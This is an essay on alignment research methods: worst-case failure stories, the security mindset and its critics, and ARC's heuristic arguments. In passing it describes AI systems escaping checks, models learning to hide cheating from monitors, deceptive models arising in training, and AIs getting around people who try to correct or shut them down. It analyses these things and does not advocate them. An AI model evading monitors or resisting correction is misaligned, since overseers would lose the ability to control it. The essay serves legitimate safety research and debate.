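He says, "I don't expect to literally have a proof-of-safety." At best he expects some convincing arguments and some years in which people have looked for a plausible failure without finding one. Experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures, and they would be needed to measure things that theory leaves open, such as whether the aligned version costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the ordinary one. Even if the theory succeeds, he expects the applied work to end up orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. He also thinks there may be a 50 per cent chance that theory has no big insights to offer, so he wants people to do theoretical and applied work at the same time.

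In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano would want anything more before letting such a system become superintelligent, such as "alignment proofs" like the security proofs in cryptography. Christiano said he would want proofs of whichever key properties people can prove, as one kind of evidence among several. He would also want experts to attack the system with hostile inputs, and to show how it could fail if one of the key claims were wrong. Another test would be to change the training in ways that seem as harmful as possible but still satisfy the assumptions of the safety argument. If the system then failed, researchers would learn that the argument was wrong before anyone relied on it.

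### Earlier versions of the demand

Christiano was already asking for worst-case guarantees in February 2018, when he wrote that good average performance on the training data is not enough, because a powerful system must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He limited this demand to what he called malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every failure in which a system gets confused. His 2021 post targeted egregious misalignment, which is closely related to malign failure, so its worst-case standard did not require an AI to make no mistakes either.

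He considered three ways of meeting the demand: training an adversary to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, proving mathematically that no such input exists, and examining the model's internal reasoning. He believed none was enough alone. An adversary may find only the easy failures. He gave the hypothetical example of a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. Searching a thousand times as long would find only about ten more failures, while the real world, which is far more complex than any training process, would keep producing others.

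In the same post he proposed making the adversary's job easier, for example by letting it control some of the model's internal computation. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops a version that Christiano set out the same year, in which the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, not produce one. For example, a model might misbehave only when it reads an order with a valid digital signature, which the adversary can't forge. In the relaxed version, the adversary can suppose that the signature is valid and look at what the model would do.

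These proposals concern the inputs to a model being trained. By 2021 Christiano was also asking about the worst model that training might produce. He needed stories for this because no model existed yet for an adversary to attack.

### The example of cryptography

Theorists often design algorithms for the worst case, but their worst case is something definite, such as a particular graph on which the algorithm runs slowly. They can describe that graph completely, by listing every point and line, which nobody can do for a story about the world. Christiano accepts that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either.

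His best precedent is early cryptography. He says that, at first, one could have described its method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. In one such story, about Rabin's encryption scheme, an eavesdropper knows that a general will send either "attack" or "retreat". Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so the eavesdropper can learn the message without factoring anything, by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches what he intercepted.

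Cryptographers eventually replaced such stories with definitions. A scheme has semantic security if seeing an encrypted message barely helps an eavesdropper with feasible computing power work out anything about the original. Rabin's basic scheme fails this test, and the usual remedy is to mix in random numbers so that the same message encrypts differently each time. Christiano says researchers likewise worked with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define interactive and zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that something is true. He hopes a precise problem underlies alignment too.

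The comparison with cryptography is a good reason to start with informal stories but a weaker reason to stay with them. Cryptographers could prove things about secrecy only after they had defined it formally, and ELK still has no formal definition of what a model knows. Christiano answers that most of computer science leaves the informal stage quickly partly because of taste, and that very few people have worked on alignment in his way.

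Dai drew the opposite lesson from cryptography. He asked why its record did not make Christiano "a lot more pessimistic about AI alignment", as it had made him. Christiano was not sure. In his experience, theorists can usually describe an attack that a security proof leaves open, and the systems stay vulnerable because people don't care enough to fix them. He thought that even an outsider with a theory background like his could quickly describe such an attack for almost any real system with a security proof. He proposed SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test case, and guessed that people already knew of a material weakness in its proof. He also doubted how far the analogy goes, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

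Christiano said that going through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways might change his mind. Muehlhauser's 2013 list includes at least one such case, a digital signature scheme that others broke two years after its designers published a security proof. The error was in the proof itself, so the case doesn't fit Christiano's picture of known attacks that nobody bothered to prevent. One case can't establish how common such errors are, but the argument for alignment would be longer than that four-page proof and would rest on vaguer terms.

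### When a failure story is good enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano said he had "a pretty low bar" and treated a story as basically plausible until somebody showed that it wasn't. He similarly told Filan (2021), who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, that he was "pretty lax" about plausibility at this stage because he hoped to find an algorithm so good that even wild failure stories about it don't hold up.

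He does require the story to have some content. He told Filan that he usually writes a few lines of pseudocode for what the network might be computing, describes a simple world in which that program does well, and adds an assumption about training that fits what people know. A common assumption is that training could find the simplest program that reaches a given score.

Working out the details of a failure story sometimes shows that it is impossible. To challenge imitative generalisation, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and has no concept of the larger objects that people care about. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate in full. But the AI could still use a model that is lower-level than people are used to, or one that is simpler than a full simulation but alien to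 them, and they would have the same difficulty understanding it.

Shah still objected that nobody can fully control what a model learns, so the breaker can always say that the designers overlooked some circumstance, that the model learned a rule which breaks down there, and that the circumstance then arose. If this counted as a plausible story, no algorithm could ever pass. Christiano said that he starts from that sort of story too, but then asks what the rule is and why it leads the model to kill people in that circumstance. He may find that some other model would have done better in training, in which case the story fails. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after a limited number of such challenges he has to accept the story. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah replied that he could not reproduce the intuitions involved and did not feel he could use the method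 himself.

This limits the standard. If two careful people can disagree about whether a failure story is plausible, then whether a proposal has "no plausible failure story" depends partly on who is judging.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Christiano's reasons for using the worst case are mostly about how to do research well, whereas other people assume the worst because they think it will happen. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He thought people often mixed them up, and he had just noticed himself doing so.

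Sometimes an opponent is looking for the bad case. Shlegeris imagines a team of ten smart people who check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. Disastrous actions may be very rare, but that doesn't help, because the AI will search for one that all ten people miss.

In other situations, most of the possibilities are bad even though nobody is looking for the bad case. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one, not that gradient descent is trying to produce deception. Shlegeris says that if half of the models training might find were aligned, we would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

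He noticed that he had been confusing these two situations, which matters because a partial fix is worth much more in one than in the other. Suppose an AI that wants to escape has 100 ways of getting past its checks, and its makers block 90 of them. The AI uses one of the other ten, so the makers have gained almost nothing. Now suppose that training produces a misaligned model 10 per cent of the time, and a new test rejects 90 per cent of the misaligned models and none of the good ones. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned falls to about 1 per cent (0.01 divided by 0.91). A difference this large ought to change what people work on, although one reviewer of the post complained that it only lists things to say when somebody calls a scenario far-fetched.

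Cryptographers also demand the worst case because a method that handles it works in easier situations too. When they invented public-key cryptography, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though most people have no such eavesdropper. If no method had worked, they would have learned that people must keep their messages out of reach in some other way. Similarly, researchers working on relaxed adversarial training assume that they have no tools for reading a model's internals. They expect to have some, but they want a method that works without them.

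The builder–breaker game mostly belongs here, so someone who finds the SmartVault stories far-fetched may be right. In such cases, Shlegeris recommends agreeing, then saying that a solution would be likely to work whatever the facts turn out to be, and that nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. This reply would no longer work if somebody did show that.

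Another reason to study bad scenarios is that work on them can do more to change the outcome. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as progress increases relative to the difficulty of the problem. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent but only about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. The same small amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at either extreme. On this model, people who think catastrophe unlikely should work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it very likely should work on worlds that are better than they expect.

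Shlegeris uses the name "Murphyjitsu" for the habit of eliminating many unlikely failures one by one. He doesn't expect a terrorist to become a data labeller and poison the training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a half per cent chance of happening, there would be about a 39 per cent chance of at least one happening. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt added that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

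Mary Phuong suggested dividing this into two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the cases in which they do. An active opponent is a reason to believe they will, whereas wanting a general solution is only a reason to work on those cases.

### From failed attacks to probable safety

Suppose the method produces a strategy for which nobody has found a failure story after some years. How safe is the strategy then? Christiano discussed a similar step with Filan, about searching for inputs that make a finished AI do something terrible. He said that if he searched for a really long time and found none, the AI would be less likely to encounter one in the real world. But that did not seem sufficient to him, since bad cases can exist and be very hard to find.

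A toy calculation shows how much depends on the breaker. The numbers are invented. Say that a new strategy has a 90 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and that breakers attack it for three years. If there is a flaw, they find it in any given year with probability d, independently of the other years. When the three years have passed without a discovery, Bayes' rule gives

chance that a flaw remains = 0.9 × (1 − d)³ / (0.9 × (1 − d)³ + 0.1)

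The chance that a flaw remains is about 7 per cent if d is 80 per cent, and about 76 per cent if d is 30 per cent. Both teams would report that they tried for three years and found nothing.

The assumption that the years are independent is also optimistic. The same people tend to have the same blind spots each year, and a builder who keeps revising a strategy until it survives a particular breaker will be left with the flaws that this breaker is bad at finding. Suppose the strong team would never think of one-fifth of possible flaws and finds the rest at the old rate of 80 per cent a year. After three years the chance of a flaw is then about 65 per cent instead of 7, and it never drops below 64 per cent however long they go on. At that point, a new breaker who thinks differently might help much more than further years of the same kind of attack.

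No one has measured d for alignment researchers, but Christiano's exchange with Shah offers a hint. Christiano had worked on iterated amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge an AI's work by breaking hard questions into easier ones. One difficult case is translation supervised by people who know only one of the two languages, since a model may learn the other language from a mass of text that nobody can break into small questions. He remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like the scheme might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had concluded that it needed more fundamental additions. He was mostly doing applied work in those years, and he says he had some story of failure almost from the start. Still, he took more than a year to see how serious a known objection was, which suggests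 that an annual rate of 80 per cent would be optimistic.

A failed search on a finished system has similar limits. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may usually find nothing and still have a small chance of finding a catastrophic input. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts will all fail about 90 per cent of the time. Yet a million uses of the system on similar inputs would cause about 100 catastrophes.

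In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that once people could no longer think of a failure story, they should try to explain why there can't be one. He thought this might give them a strong argument for security.

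## What does the security mindset ask for, and does it fit AI?

By 2017 Yudkowsky was already asking for arguments of this kind, which explain why no attack should work instead of listing the attacks that have failed. He called the habit of looking for them the security mindset, a phrase he took from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who had used it in a slightly different sense.

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) distinguishes engineers, who think about how to make things work, from security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card to send to the company with an address for delivery. His friend was surprised that ants could be posted, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He admired a University of Washington course that trained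 students to think this way. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, wondered who else could have taken it.

Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security professionals study attackers who look for weak spots. The same reader thought natural failures were often far more likely than attacks. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether training a model is more like guarding against unintended failures or against an attacker.

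### Hiding passwords or hashing them

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for the author. Coral thinks that imagining attacks and blocking each one, which Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia", is the easier half of the skill. The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions, which Coral illustrates with how computers store passwords.

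Suppose the computer keeps all the passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the file, and moves it to a protected part of the disk. Coral is still uneasy, because the users are safe only if nobody can read that part of the disk. The code that protects it might have a bug, or there might be a way to read the disk without going through that code.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and the thief may find the key too. Amber points out that the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why not, in that case, hide seven keys in seven places. The other six keys would add very little, because somebody who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. If a thief had, say, a one in ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all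 seven would be one in ten million only if the chances were independent, and they aren't. The extra code that hides the keys may even contain the bug that lets the thief in.

Coral's own solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer instead stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes whatever she types and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing in a hash doesn't open the account. As second lines of defence, Coral would still protect the file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function, and would mix random characters (a "salt") into each password before hashing it, to help people who chose weak ones.

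Next, Coral wants the designer to write down why the system is safe, using premises that somebody could check. "Nobody can guess the passwords" isn't enough, because it is just the claim that the attack fails. Coral replaces it with two premises. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ (about 1,100 trillion) possibilities. The second is that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The chance of guessing a given password is then just under one in a thousand. The limit on guesses depends on three further premises: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and there are fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about 780 billion guesses.

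Even this story has a flaw. A reader who had worked as a security consultant pointed out that someone who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on another machine, where no limit applies. The reader thought that anyone with a password below 45 bits would be lost and anyone below 80 should be uncomfortable. At a billion guesses a second, a thief would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. So the limit of a trillion guesses holds only if nobody reads the file, an assumption that hashing was supposed to make unnecessary. The mistake was easy to find because the premises had been written down.

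*Security Mindset*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, says such an argument needs as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and a conclusion that is a meaningful guarantee. The argument doesn't have to be a proof. For example, nobody has proved that any hash function is truly one-way.

### From passwords to AI

Coral treats security as a special problem because something is systematically selecting for unusual states, whether or not that something is an adversary. Suppose a program reads one kilobyte at a time, so that it has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A billion random inputs a second would not include a bad one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may be able to find one. Amber concludes that the trouble is an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but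 that the essential part is the selection, which Coral calls "the optimization part". In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral suggests that the same caution may apply to any complex system that must be robust under strong optimisation, whether the pressure comes from outside or inside.

An AI could face such pressure from at least two directions. Gradient descent searches for a model that scores well, and that model may itself search through possible plans. Yudkowsky's advice is mostly about the second kind of search. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast while its makers slept, he answered that they shouldn't have to guess how fast. The system should pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves it, which is safe at any speed if the mechanism works. It should also wait for permission to use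 a new ability, because an operator with a stop button may be too slow. He also thought that an AI that would hurt its makers if it suddenly became all-powerful was already, in a sense, trying to hurt them, and that they should build something else.

This way of thinking is also a reason to take far-fetched failures seriously. Companies used to send automatic emails from invented addresses at donotreply.com, until somebody registered the domain and started receiving the replies. Some contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post that Yudkowsky quotes from the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses such cases. An ordinary paranoid would have asked how likely anyone was to register the domain, but Coral would have noticed that the belief "these replies go nowhere" was false and changed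 the system without estimating the odds. A breaker's story can likewise show that a premise is false, even if the disaster it describes never happens.

At the end of the first dialogue, Yudkowsky tries to write such a premise for a trained system. Some settings of a network's parameters would make it work out how to kill its programmers. He wants to be able to say that gradient descent on a certain loss reaches only a region Q with certain properties, and that nothing with those properties would do this. He admits that the statement still needs refining. He doesn't say what Q is or why gradient descent would stay inside it, so he still lacks the kind of premise that hashing supplied in the password example.

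### Naming the assumption

When someone uses the phrase "security mindset" to point out a particular assumption, the designer can check it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro use it to support a more general demand. They write that because humanity might go extinct, we must adopt a security mindset and design systems that stay safe even against hostile AIs. They ask for mathematical proof because they think malicious AIs would very likely find any weakness that a proof had not ruled out. This is a serious argument, but it assumes an AI that is already hostile and asks for more certainty than Coral did.

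At other times the phrase is mostly a judgement about people. Coral tells Amber that many people, possibly including Amber, will turn out to be unable to think this way. In the second dialogue, Amber has invested in a drone company whose head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security later. Coral has never met him, but says that politely explaining a few things might only improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1.

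The dialogue also contains arguments. Coral says that nobody can add security afterwards, because every part an attacker can reach must be sound, and so must everything those parts interact with. She concludes that building the drones securely would take at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less. Amber could ask for evidence of this. She would find it much harder to check Coral's claim that people without the security mindset also have trouble recognising who has it, and a critic of that claim can't easily show that he is competent to disagree.

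There is little evidence that the security mindset is a rare gift. In a computer-security class that one reader had just taken, the exam scores had a single peak, not the two one might expect if people either had the gift or lacked it. One class can't settle the question, but Yudkowsky offers little against it beyond his own experience and Schneier's opinion that the mindset is hard to teach. Colin Percival, replying to Schneier in *Security is Mathematics* (2008), says that universities have been teaching it successfully for centuries.

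In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky complained that researchers saw proposing solutions as their own job and proving them wrong as somebody else's. It seems fair to ask the designers of a dangerous system to look for its flaws, but placing the burden of proof on them doesn't show that a flaw exists. Critics of the security industry also say that its experts are biased towards listing every possible threat, because people remember the attack that an expert failed to predict and forget the dozens of warnings that came to nothing.

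The designers' share of the burden should depend on how much harm a failure would do. One reader asked whether lax security was often sensible, since banks lose money to fraud every year and treat it as a small expense. Coral had already said something similar about software that can't destroy anything important. For AI, then, the demand depends on the further premise that people could not recover from the failure and try again. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) states this premise openly, arguing that developers will have to solve many of the problems of superintelligence on the "first critical try" because those problems do not naturally appear in weaker systems.

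### Pope's case against the comparison

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) replies to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky brought up the security mindset. Pope thinks machine learning is a strange field of its own, and that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to it.

Neural networks tolerate changes that would wreck most engineered systems. Researchers can swap nearby layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks, then add together the resulting parameter changes to get a model that is good at several of the tasks. They can also join parts of different models without further training. Small changes can do much more damage in cryptography, where adding the salt after hashing a password instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. Larger models also tend to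 learn faster and be more robust, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice as large may explode.

These examples show that networks cope well with changes that weren't chosen to break them. Coral's imaginary program also copes well with random inputs. Pope himself says that ChatGPT handled the vast majority of ordinary conversations as intended but quickly failed when a clever user tried to trick it. So the examples rebut the claim that AI is fragile in general, but not the claim that it is fragile when conditions are selected to make it fail.

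Pope's better argument is that usually nothing adapts to defeat alignment researchers' techniques. If a security measure blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers adapt, and it soon blocks almost none. But if a training technique produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent will not adapt after the first use to make it fail. Pope therefore calls such a technique "very close to a full alignment solution". If he is right, training belongs with Shlegeris's cases in which nobody is looking for the bad outcome and a partial fix helps a lot.

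Pope accepts that users attack deployed models, but argues that the model itself is not the attacker. ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it misbehave. He also thinks that no mind could be safe against every input. Enough pain or hunger could make any human act badly, but we don't conclude that all humans have bad values. Pope cares whether an AI tries to avoid the inputs that would corrupt it, as people try to avoid torture. He thought GPT-4 already showed a weak preference of this sort. He was judging the chatbots of early 2023, though, not the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

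Pope also criticizes MIRI's analogy between training a model and evolution, which left humans fond of ice cream. He argues that evolution selects genomes, which set up how a brain learns, and each person then learns from the world they grow up in. In his view, a hunter on the savannah and a child in an ice-cream shop are two learners with different training, rather than one trained system that changed its behaviour after moving somewhere new. If he is right, the comparison is weak evidence about whether a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so afterwards.

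Pope ends with a joke about a parenting book that offers provable control over your children's goals. A reader replied that parents do childproof their houses. This is fair, but childproofing makes the house safer without changing the child's values, and Pope's objection is mainly about values.

### Who, or what, is the adversary?

The same reader suggested that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, but he agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would be appropriate if researchers created one. The reader agreed that training is not trying to trick anyone, but thought that people still had to reason about it as a search. They disagree about how often that search will produce a misaligned AI, and about how much its makers should worry before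 it exists.

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), separates the two stages. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using better oversight and training that holds up in new situations. In case this fails, they treat the finished model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This second line of defense borrows heavily from computer security, and Pope's argument is not a reason to leave it out.

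The plan's first stage also comes with a warning that developers may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on its tasks, and training penalises it whenever the monitor detects the cheating. The model can escape the penalty by becoming honest or by cheating in ways that the monitor misses. Either way it avoids the penalty, so something else has to favour honesty. A monitor that caught 99 per cent of cheating before this training might catch far less afterwards. MIRI makes the same point about training against dangerous thoughts, which may drive them "underground".

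This limits the 99 per cent argument. Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to a technique from one run to the next, but within a single run it adapts the model to whatever the developers reward. A 99 per cent success rate therefore supports Pope's conclusion only if the developers can measure it with a test the model wasn't trained to pass. The builder in the ELK game had the same problem, because both reporters passed every test the owners could set.

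*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) tries to show that the problem goes deeper. The post admits that few people find talk of "weird selection forces" compelling, and looks for a more concrete reason to worry. Suppose developers remove every text about a dangerous subject from the training data and assume the model will know nothing about it. That holds for a weak learner, but a very strong one may work out what was removed from the gap it left. If the assumption is false, the developers would be better off with a less capable model, so the model's ability works against them even though nobody means any harm. The argument depends on the assumption being false, and the post doesn't indicate how often that happens. Greater ability may also help a model understand what its makers wanted.

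Another reply is that even if Pope's figure is right, people will rely on it many times. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, partly because AI systems will face so many situations. If 20 developers each used a technique that works 99 per cent of the time, and their results were independent, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure. How alarming that is depends on whether other people could contain a failure or whether a single one could kill everyone. But the results may not be independent. If the technique works because of some general fact about neural networks, it may work for all 20 developers or for none.

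Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison with computer security in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of the evidence they expected. The complaint is partly justified here. The analogy shows that a strong search can find rare flaws, but it can't show that training will produce a system that searches for ways to harm us.

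MIRI's *The Problem*, written independently of the book, argues that a system good at long, difficult tasks will keep pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. If the goal is wrong and people try to correct it or shut the system down, the system will try to get around them as it would any other obstacle. This would make the trained system an adversary in the full sense. But the argument assumes that the goal is wrong. MIRI supports that assumption partly with the analogy to evolution, which Pope rejects, and partly by saying that developers grow AIs without understanding them and so cannot check which goals they have. The second reason shows that we don't know what the goals are, but not that they are bad.

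### Insecure software that nobody can fix

Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about a similar comparison in 2021, in the comments on *My research methodology*. Christiano had called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this bizarre, because he thought they agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. He worried that a newcomer would think it happened only if somebody added unusual code, not if they simply trained a giant model to please human raters.

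Christiano said he was relying on a more basic intuition. If code he had written was searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something had gone badly wrong. That outcome might be the default in the sense that wildly insecure software is, but in both cases he felt that the designer had made an avoidable mistake.

Yudkowsky thought AI alignment was in a worse state than ordinary bad security. In a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, a program accepts more data than it has room for, and the surplus overwrites other parts of memory. Programmers know how to prevent this by checking the length first. He said nobody could yet show in concrete detail how safe code would work for preventing misalignment.

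Another reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet you could reliably make money betting that real bridges will stay up when finished. The reply was that somebody first has to be able to sketch a bridge that would stay up. If someone asked Christiano for a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he would first ask why that should be possible. He hoped for a worst-case solution only for failures in which a designer's own code works against the designer.

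Misalignment may be avoidable in principle even if nobody knows how to avoid it. The comparison with software supports Christiano's view that it is avoidable in principle, because people have invented ways to remove whole classes of software flaw, as hashing did for stolen password files. But storing plain passwords became an avoidable mistake only after somebody had invented hashing. The comparison therefore gives a reason to look for a similar invention in alignment, but very little reason to expect one soon.

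Christiano saw the written argument that the security mindset requires as a more distant stopping point for his kind of research, but he expected experiments to increasingly replace theory as the research moved toward it. Abram Demski later described the builder–breaker game as an exercise in the security mindset.

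## What has taken the place of a proof?

Since 2022, ARC has looked for such an argument in a kind of mathematics less strict than proof. A heuristic argument builds to an estimate step by step, as a proof builds to a theorem, but the estimate can change when someone notices a connection the argument left out. ARC hopes to write heuristic arguments about neural networks, for which it does not expect to find proofs.

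In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) began with how mathematicians already reason about statements they cannot prove. If you know how likely A and B each are, but nothing about how they are related, you can provisionally multiply the two probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. They call this the presumption of independence. Every other step in the arguments they study is ordinary deduction, and anyone who finds a link between A and B can revise the estimate.

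### From ten conditions to nine

Suppose a model does something disastrous only when ten conditions hold at once, and each condition holds for one input in ten. If nobody knows of any link between them, the estimated probability of disaster is (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. Then somebody studies the network and finds that two of the conditions always occur together, perhaps because both depend on the same word in the prompt. Only nine separate conditions remain, so the estimate rises to 1 in a billion. If somebody then finds that two of the nine can never occur together, it drops to zero.

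On the original estimate, testing the model on random inputs would produce one disaster in about 10 billion runs. Checking that each condition holds a tenth of the time takes perhaps a few hundred runs.

Number theory has many real arguments of this sort. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below N has roughly a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, so the argument gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it. The two events are in fact linked, since if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

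The same reasoning would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities include the uncertainty from chance, but not the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection.

A harder case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If cubes were scattered at random, one would expect infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, very thinly spread, with about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which alone would be weak evidence of a mistake, since it had about a 5 per cent chance of happening. But some difficult algebra shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a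 solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

Such estimates are usually more accurate. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What remains of a proof

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports that the statement is true, false, or not settled by the proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, even if the set is empty. It needs to consider arguments together because two good arguments can point in opposite directions, which cannot happen with two correct proofs.

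Such a program would keep much of what made proof attractive. The premises would be explicit, and a machine could follow the argument even if no human understood it. The estimate would cover every input in a specified distribution, including inputs nobody had tried, but only on average, so even a very low estimate would not meet a worst-case standard.

Unlike a proof, the estimator would not provide certainty, and a correct step could move its estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the guess worse.

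It is also hard to call the result a guarantee. The stated rate would follow if one added the premise that nobody has missed an important connection. But adding that premise is close to assuming that the estimate is right, much as "nobody can guess the passwords" assumed that the attack fails.

Christiano and colleagues accept these losses because they doubt that the alternatives will work for large networks. Formal verification requires perfect confidence, and they see no clear reason to expect proofs even of very simple properties of very small models. Interpretability researchers try to help people understand what a network is doing, but the network may not work in a way that people can understand. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine the two approaches.

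They did not have a satisfactory estimator. They listed six properties that one should have, for example that an irrelevant argument should not change its guess, and knew of no program with all six. One simple method even produces impossible answers. Take five quantities, y₁ to y₅, each with a variance of 1 (variance measures spread, so it can't be negative). Neighbouring quantities have a covariance of 0.9, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together, and the other covariances are unknown. If the estimator sets the unknown ones to zero, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ comes out as

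5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2

A better guess is that the covariance is multiplied by 0.9 with each step along the row, which gives about +1. Christiano and colleagues could make this repair when the known links form a simple pattern, but not in general. Earlier methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, such as logical induction, did not fill the gap, because they would learn to trust heuristic arguments only after seeing them make good predictions.

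### The same picture for a different reason

ARC wanted heuristic arguments for two purposes, one of which was eliciting latent knowledge. In the SmartVault example, the predictor may forecast a reassuring camera image because the diamond will be safe, or because a thief will have tampered with the camera. Training a reporter to tell these cases apart had failed in theory. The owners might instead be able to use a heuristic argument to examine why the predictor made its forecast.

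The vault might also have a scale under the pedestal. In the training clips, the camera and the scale each indicate a diamond half the time, and they always agree. If they were independent, both would indicate a diamond only a quarter of the time. A good explanation of this agreement would trace the predictor's forecasts for both sensors back to some part of its computation that tracks the diamond. In a new clip, the predictor again forecasts that both sensors will indicate a diamond, but this time because a thief is going to fool them. The explanation that worked for the training clips doesn't account for this forecast, so the owners can reject the plan.

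Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause. The owners learn only that the usual reason for a good picture is missing. They don't have to find out which part of the network represents the diamond, and no reporter has to describe the theft.

That may be too little to act on. A new kind of lock that protects the diamond would also make the predictor forecast a good picture for an unfamiliar reason, causing false alarms. If a few thieves had successfully tampered with the sensors in the training clips, the explanation might include tampering among the usual causes, and later tampering would not set off the alarm. The explanation also needs the right level of detail, since "the predictor expects both sensors to indicate a diamond" fits the honest clip and the theft equally well. Christiano and colleagues said that neither this use of heuristic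 arguments nor their use for rare failures was straightforward.

### Estimating rare outputs

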